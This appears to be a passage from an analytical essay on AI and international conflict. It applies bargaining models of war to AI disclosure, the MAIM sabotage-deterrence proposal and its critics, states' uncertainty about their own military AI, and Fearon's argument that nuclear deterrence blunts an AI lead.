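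In the example, suppose the leader can spend 0.1 to make its lead grow, and the rival can see whether it does. If the lead grows, there is war, and the leader ends up with 0.3 after subtracting the 0.1 it spent. If the lead does not grow, the leader can keep the peace by giving the rival 0.7 today and 0.5 tomorrow, keeping 0.8 for itself. The leader therefore chooses not to increase its lead, and there is no war.

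If the leader can invest in secret, its rival can't simply trust it not to, because a trusted leader could spend 0.1 and gain 0.5 tomorrow. But the leader won't always invest either, because the rival would then always attack and the 0.1 would be wasted. In one equilibrium, the leader invests 60 percent of the time and offers all of today's prize whether or not it has invested. The rival attacks 80 percent of the time, so an investment has a 20 percent chance of bringing the leader 0.5. The average gain is therefore 0.1, which is what the leader spent.

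In two out of five of these attacks, the leader has not invested. Secrecy also lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.42. Debs and Monteiro have applied their theory to the Iraq War, which the United States and its allies began in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

The effect of disclosure therefore depends partly on when it comes. If a rival can see a government decide to pursue a dangerous lead, and can threaten to stop it, the rival may deter the attempt. But if it learns of growth that nobody can or will halt, it faces the problem Powell described. Both situations can arise with AI. A government can decide to fund an enormous project, but companies also improve their models to compete for customers, and they would probably continue regardless of a foreign rival's threats.

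### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI could also make promises harder to believe than in an ordinary arms race. A state that breaks an agreement usually risks losing trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep them in place, would have little to fear from such penalties. Unless the leading state could bind itself before gaining that advantage, its rivals would have to either rely on its goodwill or stop it from getting there.

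In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built it and kept control might dominate everyone else, and one that lost control might endanger everyone. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open physical attack. Knowing that rivals would respond this way, each state would hold back, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

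The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM states would act before a rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so they think it could work even if the victim never found out who was responsible.

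States can sabotage only what they know about, so MAIM depends on rivals seeing each other's progress. This monitoring could start with espionage and develop into agreed inspections. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss their limits and respond to violations in steps, so that a government would be warned before a serious attack.

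MAIM resembles the case in which Debs and Monteiro found that peace holds. A state can see a rival's investment and stop it, which deters the rival from investing. MAIM's critics have doubted that states could detect, stop, or deter a rival's investment in AI.

The best-known critique is a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could strike enough of the other's AI sector to make the threat credible. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's frontier projects vulnerable, and think that protecting them would take so much time and effort that a developer would become less competitive.

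The threat of sabotage may fail to deter even if the sabotage would work. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a state which halts its own programme loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged. In the investment example, suppose the rival responds with sabotage that stops the growth and does no other damage. If the sabotage works, the leader loses only the 0.1 it invested. If the sabotage fails, the investment returns 0.5. The leader should therefore invest whenever sabotage is more than 20 percent likely to fail. The threat of war deters the leader much more effectively because war would harm it far more, but war would also harm the rival more than sabotage would.

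Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Such a state would have to divert resources from research to protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking others. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for warnings, but a weaker case that they would end in peace, since a rival that has confirmed its worst fears may conclude that it has to fight.

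Much of the dispute concerns whether a state could tell when to act. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to keep a near-paranoid watch on the other for a moment that neither could identify, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI, a research organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tested the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that states will not remain passive, but finds that the proposal does not yet meet those conditions.

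Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. They accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold. David Abecassis objected that recursive AI development might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if the warning time proves too short.

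*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) examines what happens when states monitor each other's AI development poorly. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a drive towards superintelligence. It might also miss a real breakthrough. A government that believed missing one would be fatal could attack on weak evidence. Its rival might foresee this and attack first, even if neither state had initially intended to attack.

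Arnold also points out that a state under MAIM would have good reason to make its AI look worse than it is, to avoid sabotage. In the previous section's example, by contrast, a weak state wanted to look strong to get a better offer. A rival that knew about both incentives could not safely believe either a boast or a modest claim. It would want to check for itself, but the access that lets a state monitor a rival's AI may also let it steal the technology and speed up its own development.

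Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to escalate too early, but they think any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. MAIM's inspections and gradual warnings are meant to reduce these dangers. Their argument answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but the inspections and warnings still depend on visibility that the critics think states will lack.

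The critics also disagree about whether AI will produce a shift large and rapid enough to justify such risks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that automated AI research first could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks most new capabilities will take years to bring practical advantages. If he is right, no single disclosure would reveal a shift as large as Powell's condition requires. But Mazarr acknowledges that a government that expected a sudden leap could still attack.

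Some governments might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. An American disclosure would help a government that planned to copy AGI decide what to copy, and sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to obtain.

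### Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable

MAIM works only while states can disable each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

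Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make their AI sectors resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. He thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would not work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI sector more resilient, both to deter conflict and to avoid disrupting American progress.

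In the two-day example, greater resilience can prevent war if it comes early enough. Suppose better protection reduces the rival's chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.6. War is then worth 1.0 to the rival, so offering it all of today's prize is just enough to keep the peace, even after the leader proves that its lead is growing. With still better protection, the leader can keep some of the prize. But protection takes time to build and also shifts power toward the leader, so a rival that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished.

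Protection is also less useful against the cheap attacks that worry Mueller, since a state may try them even if they will probably fail. An AI sector has many possible targets, and protecting most of them may achieve little if an attacker can attack the rest. The defender also pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks.

Mueller's chapter includes both concealment and reassurance among the ways to avert attack, and the editors' introduction gives transparency as an example of reassurance. A government would struggle to pursue both concealment and reassurance fully, because it might have to reveal facilities it had hidden for their protection to convince a rival that its lead was not growing.

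## When states do not know their own AI-enabled strength

A government can conceal or prove its strength only if it knows what that strength is, and a government with new military AI may not know. Its models may do well on tests, but nobody has seen its armed forces use them in a major war. This ignorance can keep the peace, but only under conditions that are easily disrupted.

### Shared ignorance

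In the earlier example, B knew whether its secret AI worked and A did not, so A risked war by offering too little. Suppose B does not know either. B would still win with probability 0.6 if the AI works well and 0.3 if it works badly, and both sides think there is a 40 percent chance that it works well. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B's average chance of winning is 0.42, so it expects 0.32 from a war. A offers 0.32, B accepts, and A keeps 0.68, the same amount it would keep on average if it had proof of B's strength. A knows no more than before, but it can make a safe offer because B no longer knows anything that A does not.

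Peace holds in this example because the two governments agree on B's average chance of winning, not because uncertainty makes either of them more afraid to fight. To B, a war that it has either a 0.3 or a 0.6 chance of winning is worth as much, on average, as a war it knows it has a 0.42 chance of winning.

Shared ignorance can also help prevent war when a lead may be growing. In the two-day example, the rival could infer from the leader's silence that the lead was growing. If the leader does not know either, its silence reveals nothing, and a mildly suspicious rival accepts a generous offer. But if both sides put the chance of growth above 0.6, the rival still attacks, so the commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is certain that the lead will grow.

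### Learning in secret

Governments can reduce their own ignorance. Gibilisco and colleagues note that Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. American administrations privately tried to gauge the domestic political damage a war would cause before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

In the model, B's strength is a number s that neither side knows at first. It is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width δ centred on zero, so δ measures how uncertain the two sides are. Before A makes its final offer, B can learn s at a cost k. A cannot see whether B has done so or what B has found.

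If the two states fight, B wins with probability p + λs and bears a cost of cB − (1 − λ)s, where p is B's average chance of winning, cB is its average cost of fighting, and λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, s affects only the odds of victory, which matter to both sides, and when λ is 0, it affects only B's cost of fighting. B's expected payoff from war is p − cB + s for any value of λ.

Suppose s affects only the odds, B's average chance of winning is 0.5, war costs each side 0.1, and the spread δ is 0.3. B's true chance of winning lies between 0.35 and 0.65. If B has not learned its strength, it expects a payoff of 0.4 from war, so A offers 0.4 and B accepts without fighting.

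If learning is free, B always learns, and A knows this. B may now expect anything from 0.25 to 0.55 from a war, and it refuses any offer below what it expects. If A raises its offer slightly, it wins over a B that would otherwise have refused, and saves the 0.2 that war would destroy. But A also gives more to every weaker B, which would have accepted anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the offer is 0.2 above what the weakest B expects, so A offers 0.45. A third of the time, B expects more than this and refuses, and war follows.

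The general formula for A's offer to a B that knows its strength is:

p − cB + (cA + cB − δ/2)/(2 − λ)

A never offers more than the strongest B could expect from war. With these numbers the formula gives 0.4 + 0.05, or 0.45.

Learning its own strength raises B's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.467, because B takes the better offer when it is weak and fights when it is strong. A's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.467. A loses 0.067 more than B gains, which is the expected loss from a war that destroys 0.2 and has a one-in-three chance of occurring.

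If A could see B's results, the two states would not fight. B would average 0.4, the same as if it had never tested, so it would have no reason to test. In this example, peace is certain if both sides know B's strength or if neither does.

### Why moderate learning costs bring the most war

B's benefit from learning its strength depends on the offer it expects. If it expects 0.4, there is an even chance that a test will show it to be stronger than average. It would then fight and gain 0.075 on average, which makes the test worth 0.0375. If B expects 0.45, a test would change its decision only a third of the time and bring an average gain of 0.05 when it did, so the test is worth about 0.017. B therefore benefits most from a test when it expects an offer that leaves it indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is the offer A would naturally make if B did not know its strength.

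If testing costs less than 0.017, B always tests, and if it costs more than 0.0375, B never does. Between those two figures, neither always testing nor never testing is stable. Suppose testing costs 0.026. If A believed that B had not tested, A would offer 0.4, and B would do better to test. If A believed that B had tested, A would offer 0.45, and B would do better not to test. In equilibrium, A offers 0.425 and B tests about 92 percent of the time.

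The chance of war in this case is 38 percent, compared with 33 percent when learning is free. A higher cost makes B test less often, which by itself would reduce the risk. But A also offers less, because B is less likely to have tested, and this raises the risk by more. As the cost approaches 0.0375, A's offer falls to 0.4 and the chance of war rises to 43 percent. Above 0.0375, B stops testing and the chance of war drops to zero.

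This abrupt change matters for AI because better evaluation methods make testing cheaper. In the example, lowering the cost of testing from 0.04 to 0.037 would raise the chance of war from zero to 43 percent. B would gain almost nothing, while A's expected payoff would drop from 0.6 to about 0.48. Lowering the cost further would reduce the chance of war, but never below 33 percent.

The outcome also depends on whether A can make its offer before B decides whether to test. If it can, A could offer B enough to make testing not worthwhile. With a learning cost of 0.026, B would accept any offer slightly above 0.425 without testing. Gibilisco and colleagues think this sequence may suit a scheduled summit, and that their main version, in which A cannot anticipate when B will learn, is closer to a fast-moving crisis.

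Early talks would therefore be valuable, but in their model a deal ends the dispute for good. Real states can test their forces after signing. If B accepted 0.4 and later discovered that its chance of winning was 0.65, it would expect 0.55 from a war and demand better terms. There would still be a deal that both sides preferred to war, but A would have to decide whether to believe B, which brings back the information problem. An agreement made before either side knows its own strength may last only until one of them learns it.

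### When more uncertainty brings more peace

In most versions of the model, greater uncertainty about B's strength makes war more likely. Gibilisco and colleagues found an exception, which depends on A offering B less when B knows its own strength than when it does not.

If A believes that B knows its own strength, A offers less than an untested B would accept when the spread in B's possible war payoffs is more than twice the combined costs of war, or 0.4 in the example. Suppose the spread is 0.6, so that a B that knows its strength might expect anything from 0.1 to 0.7. Satisfying the strongest versions of B would require such a large concession that A offers only 0.3, which a weak B will take. But a B that has not tested expects 0.4 from war and refuses. A war can then start because A wrongly believed that B knew its strength. If B had tested, there was a one-in-three chance that it would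 have found itself weak enough to accept.

Learning can prevent war in such cases. Greater uncertainty can make war slightly less likely if it leads B to test every time rather than most of the time. This requires a wide spread, a moderate cost of learning, and uncertainty at least partly about B's own costs. If the uncertainty is only about the odds of victory, more of it never makes war less likely, because A's offer to an informed B falls so quickly as uncertainty grows that testing becomes less attractive.

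The exception is narrow. The model's formulas imply that the risk of war falls in this way only if B might discover that it would gain more from the fighting itself, perhaps through popularity at home, than A would lose from the war. No deal could then satisfy both sides, so the case lies outside the usual bargaining theory of war. The effect is also small. In one illustration by Gibilisco and colleagues, the chance of war falls from about 71 to 67 percent as the spread in B's possible costs of war passes 0.9, when war could bring B anything from a loss of 0.55 to a gain of 0.35. With a spread below 0.4, B would not test at all and there would be no war.

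Uncertainty about whether military AI works is mainly uncertainty about who would win a war. This model therefore gives little reason to hope that increasing this uncertainty would make war less likely. It does give a reason to prefer both states being uncertain to one state secretly knowing the truth.

### Doubts about victory and doubts about costs

The distinction between odds and costs also affects what negotiators can do. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked whether any procedure, including repeated offers, mediation and arbitration, could guarantee peace. They required only that either side could always reject a settlement and use force. They did not have to examine every procedure separately, because any procedure's outcome can be reproduced by a simpler game in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie.

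Research has found that any procedure that always keeps the peace must give a state the same share, on average, whatever it privately knows. If a strong state received more than a weak one without any risk of war, the weak state would act as if it were strong. Hidden strength or resolve can therefore bring a state better terms only if there is some chance of war.

If the only private information is about costs, one simple settlement always works. Suppose both sides know that B has an even chance of winning, but only B knows its cost of war, which is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. An arbitrator can propose an equal split. B never expects more than 0.5 from fighting, so it accepts, and A prefers 0.5 to the 0.4 it expects from a war. War can still happen because of how the two sides bargain. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model, where A makes a single final offer, A would offer only 0.45 and there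 would be a 25 percent chance of war.

Private information about the odds of victory is harder to deal with. In the main example, where B's chance of winning lies between 0.35 and 0.65, the strongest B expects 0.55 from a war and A expects 0.4. A fixed settlement that gave B between 0.55 and 0.6 would give each state at least what it expects from war, whatever B had learned. B would have no reason to test, since it would accept whatever the result. But A would keep at most 0.45 under this settlement, and it expects 0.467 from making its own offer and risking war, so it would not choose the settlement unless someone else persuaded it to.

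If war cost each side only 0.05, no procedure could guarantee peace. The strongest B would expect 0.6 from war and A would expect 0.45, which add up to 0.05 more than there is to divide. A procedure that guaranteed peace would have to give every B at least 0.6, leaving A at most 0.4, so A would rather fight. In general, no procedure can guarantee peace if the combined costs of war are below a threshold. With these odds the threshold is 0.15, the difference between A's average chance of winning and its chance against the strongest B. An outside power could cover the 0.05 shortfall by paying the two sides that amount to settle.

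The result implies that the low-cost attacks on AI programmes that worry Mueller are especially hard to prevent by negotiation. Such attacks lower the total cost of fighting, while uncertainty about what military AI can do raises how high that cost must be for negotiation to prevent war. Fey and Ramsay give the 1973 Arab-Israeli War as an example of uncertainty about military performance. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they did not know how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

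National security experts interviewed for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI could lower the political costs of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government may not know how far its AI would spare its own soldiers, or how much its public would then tolerate.

### How a state could test its military AI

Even specialists know little about how AI will affect combat. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), describes research on the question as being at an early stage. It offers a preliminary assessment of how AI could affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the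 most expendable robots*, the report's central finding is that a large swarm of cheap drones would beat a smaller force of better ones. That finding uses a mathematical model that dates from the First World War. A government that relied on it would be estimating its strength from theory rather than experience.

Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and officials, and none was confident they could predict AI's effects on security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. All 18 came from American institutions, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether Chinese leaders have the same doubts.

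Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that could not do so to someone facing a feast with a jaw wired shut. Fearon similarly argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but a state would still have to build factories, train people and settle thousands of practical questions before it had a new military capability. If state B disclosed its best model during this lag, state A would learn something about B's technology but not how strong B's forces were, because B would not know either.

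The model itself may be hard to judge. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can do many tasks only when it has enough computing power to reason at length. A developer that tested its model with less might therefore underestimate it.

A state can try to learn more through evaluations, exercises and limited wars. Evaluations run in a data centre are relatively cheap and hard for rivals to observe. But Fearon warns that forecasts of unprecedented military events rely on many assumptions, and that it would be hard to tell whether AI had improved them or made them badly misleading. Evaluations may therefore give a government private information that is inaccurate. Exercises test people and equipment together, but they cost more and foreign intelligence services can usually observe them. Limited wars provide the most realistic test, and a state can also learn from a conflict in which other countries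 use its weapons.

Rivals may see that a test has happened without seeing its results. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that a state might deliberately publicise an exercise while censoring what it learned. In the main example, B would gain from this because A would raise its offer from 0.4 to 0.45 as soon as it knew that B had tested. B would therefore accept a cost of up to 0.067 for a test that A could see, but only up to 0.0375 for one that A could not. For costs between those figures, making the exercise visible but not its results would raise the chance of war from zero to a third. Revealing that military AI tests have taken place could therefore do harm if the results stayed secret.

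Learning about a new weapon can reduce conflict when both sides see the results. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about whether cannons worked contributed to conflict, but later demonstrations in battle reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together. AI may be harder to learn about from battle, since a software update can change what a weapon does and make its past performance a poor guide to its current abilities.

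Some information about a military's difficulties is public even in peacetime. RAND (2026) studied the direction and challenges of the Chinese military's AI programme using more than 100 articles from journals linked to the armed forces. If officers openly discuss such problems, a rival may be able to tell that their government is unsure of its own strength.

### When a state cannot trust its own systems

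Fearon describes another way that uncertainty about its own forces could restrain a state. AI is likely to make military systems easier to hack. A government cannot be sure that its own systems have not been hacked, and when something fails, it may not know whether an enemy or its own engineers are responsible. This should make it less confident of carrying out almost any complex operation, in attack or defence. If both sides have this problem to roughly the same degree, Fearon thinks it could be "a mild force for peace" because starting an operation becomes riskier (Kreps and colleagues).

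The bargaining model helps show when he would be right. If hacking weakened A and B equally no matter who attacked, A's doubts about its own forces would be offset by its hopes that B's would fail, and the odds would not change. The risk of hacking therefore restrains states only if it hurts the attacker more than the defender. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, A's chance of winning was 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did. If the risk of hacking reduced the attacker's chance by 0.05, A's chance would be 0.6 whoever struck first, and the bargaining range would return to its full width.

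Fearon also considers the case in which only one side has the problem. An AI that could find every enemy intrusion and disable the enemy's command systems would greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without its rival noticing. If both sides had such AI, he thinks the net effect would be unclear. Defenders could also find and remove intrusions faster, which would make their systems safer but remove the doubts that had made them cautious.

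A successful intrusion also creates an unusual kind of private information, because the attacker may know more about the victim's strength than the victim does. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. B thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.4 from a war. But A has planted a flaw in B's systems that cuts B's real chance to 0.2, so A expects 0.7. Their demands add up to 1.1, so no deal satisfies both. A could correct B's mistake by showing it the flaw, but B would then repair it, a difficulty much like the one Japan faced in 1904.

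### Overconfident leaders

In the examples so far, the governments that lacked information knew that they lacked it. But leaders with an untested force may assume that it works. Mueller lists hubris and a feeling of invincibility among the attitudes through which the AI race could make leaders more interested in using force. Russia's leaders knew little about Japan's army in 1904, and this did not make them cautious.

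Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war but puts its own chance at 0.65. After losing 0.1 to the fighting, each expects to get 0.55 from war, so together they demand 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. Neither has hidden anything, so the problem is not private information, and neither side's statements about its own strength would reassure the other. If only B were overconfident, A could still keep the peace by giving B 0.55, though that is more than B's strength justifies.

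Testing may then reduce the danger instead of creating it. If accurate exercises showed both governments that their chances were even, there would again be deals that both would accept. Unlike building weapons, testing can show a state that it is weaker than it believed, but a government that is sure of victory has little reason to pay for a test.

Uncertainty about AI may not make states cautious, and statistical studies of uncertainty and war do not settle whether it will. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. These were recommendations in an exercise, not decisions about war, but they suggest that people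 facing the same uncertain situation will act on what they already believe about the technology.

Pruet and colleagues think a better understanding of AI could make war either less or more likely. A government is less likely to attack pre-emptively if it thinks it has time to respond to a disruption, but it may find preventive war attractive if it fears a rival is about to gain an advantage. Better understanding can also make a state confident enough of victory to attack. They suspect that doubts about AI have so far led governments to put off costly decisions, possibly creating a "period of false stability". A government could end this period by testing its forces in secret, or by persuading itself without any test that they would win.

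## Why relative AI standing may matter less than feared

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, argues that a lead in AI would give a state little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival. In every example so far, better AI raised a state's chance of winning and victory was worth having, but Fearon doubts that it is worth having when the loser has nuclear weapons. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary military claims about all of them.

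### Punishment without victory

In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's people. Fearon adopts the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed world politics mainly by removing this step. A nuclear-armed country that is losing every battle can still destroy the winner's cities, so its survival depends much less on the size of its army or economy.

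Fearon's example is North Korea. Its economy is minuscule, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Without nuclear weapons, it would be nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into disarming despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon sees no reason why the United States would do better if AI made its economy much larger. He acknowledges that North Korea isn't a perfect test, since it can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

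The odds of victory matter little when an attack could provoke a nuclear strike. Suppose, for illustration, that state A holds 0.6 of a disputed prize worth 1, and AI raises its chance of winning the whole prize in a war to 0.8. A's losses from the fighting would be 0.1, so it expects 0.7 from a war, which is 0.1 more than it has now. But state B might respond with a nuclear strike that A would count as a loss of 10. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of that strike is below 1 percent. Even if AI made A certain to win the war, the limit would rise only to 3 percent.

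To make conquest worthwhile, AI would therefore have to remove B's ability to retaliate. It could do this by helping A destroy B's nuclear weapons before B used them, or by giving A a nearly perfect defence against them.

### Disarming first strikes

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. Fearon expects this to take thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the strike would succeed only 37 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. The attacker could duplicate some steps, but a single software error might disable the duplicates too.

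A leader would also need to know that the strike would be this reliable. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal, so any estimate of its reliability would have to come from simulations built on untested assumptions. Operators of a national air traffic system, by contrast, can learn from its faults because it runs every day.

The defender can make the task even harder. Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI could know the choice before the order went out, and a defender could likewise move its missile launchers at random. Decoys would multiply the targets. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

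Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Missing information is a safer basis for the argument, because someone may find a good enough solution to a hard computing problem, but no computer can recover what its sensors never picked up.

A cyberattack might disable a state's nuclear weapons or the network that commands them. Fearon thinks the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. States already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could do so more strictly. They could protect messages that must go by radio with both encryption and random code tables printed on paper.

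### Perfect defence

Fearon considers a perfect missile shield even less likely than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add cheap decoys. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers do with drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

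Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons. He regards mass mind control as fanciful, and compares debates that allow any imaginable AI capability to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics permits, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research immediately. Racing to get such AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

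Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a secure deterrent could be expensive and create new dangers. Some of his countermeasures are alarming. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but its owner may be unable to call it back. A government that found a foreign nuclear device in one of its ports during a crisis might conclude that war had begun. Nuclear weapons might therefore continue to prevent conquest while accidental nuclear war became more likely.

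### An auction in risk

Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger wrestler may win even if the other cares more about winning. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

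Suppose A wants territory that B holds. The territory is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, a state that gives way gets nothing, and each state counts nuclear war as a loss of 99. A would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 1 percent (1/(1 + 99)) to win the territory, and B would accept up to about 3 percent (3/(3 + 99)) to keep it. B can therefore raise the risk beyond what A will accept, and A's chance of winning a conventional war doesn't enter the calculation.

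Even imperfect defences would raise the risk of nuclear war that A would accept. If AI-guided defences halved the damage A expected from such a war, A would accept a risk of about 2 percent, still less than B would. If they cut the damage by more than two-thirds, A would accept more risk than B. That is far short of a perfect defence, so an AI lead might win A some concessions on matters that B cares about only moderately. A would find it much harder to win a contest over B's survival, for which B would accept a far greater risk.

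### What this means for disclosure

If Fearon is right, revealing AI strength would prevent or provoke few wars between nuclear states. A low offer from A risked war because a strong B would fight, a weak B would not, and A did not know which it faced. But if all-out war would harm B far more than losing the prize, even a strong B will not start one to get a better offer. A still needs to know how much risk B would take, but it cannot learn that from any test of B's AI.

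A growing lead also becomes less frightening to the rival. In the two-day example, the rival attacked because a growing lead would leave it with nothing tomorrow. Suppose its nuclear weapons secured it 0.5 tomorrow whether or not the lead grew. An offer of 0.7 today would then bring its total to 1.2, which is what it could expect from war, so the leader could prove that its lead was growing without giving the rival a reason to attack. AI would keep changing the two states' abilities, but what each could take by force would shift too little to meet Powell's condition.

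Fearon concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify an intense arms race or a military strike. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and that it will spread distrust that stops societies from acting together.

### Where an AI lead could still matter

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers also quarrel over places they would not risk their cities for. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize such territory, or stop another state from doing so. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers must expose themselves to advance, and better sensors will make them easier to hit.

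The political scientist Alex Weisiger is also sceptical about easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he points out that Germany took an enormous risk to defeat France in 1940. If the French and British generals had recognised the German plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A very capable AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. An enemy would also look for the AI's blind spots. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and even netting. An army of superhumanly fast machines would lose many of its machines, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

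Weisiger adds that winning battles may not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. But he expects the gap between armed forces that use AI well and those that are unprepared to widen. A non-nuclear state facing such a gap has no nuclear deterrent of its own to offset it, so the information and commitment problems apply to it in full. It might seek nuclear weapons, which would give its rivals a reason to attack before it acquired them.

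Taiwan is the most important case in between. It has no nuclear weapons, but a war over it could bring China and the United States into conflict. Fearon thinks that if China got AI-enhanced targeting first, it might disable American forces in the region early in an attack. The United States could make its missiles harder to find by spreading them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but this would take time, so even a temporary lead could matter. If Beijing knew of such a lead and Washington did not, Washington might also overrate its ability to deter an attack.

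### What would make preventive attack attractive

In a paper they later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out what would push a leader towards preventive attack. According to Import AI, which quotes the paper at length, they use four variables: the shift in power the leader expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether the leader thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

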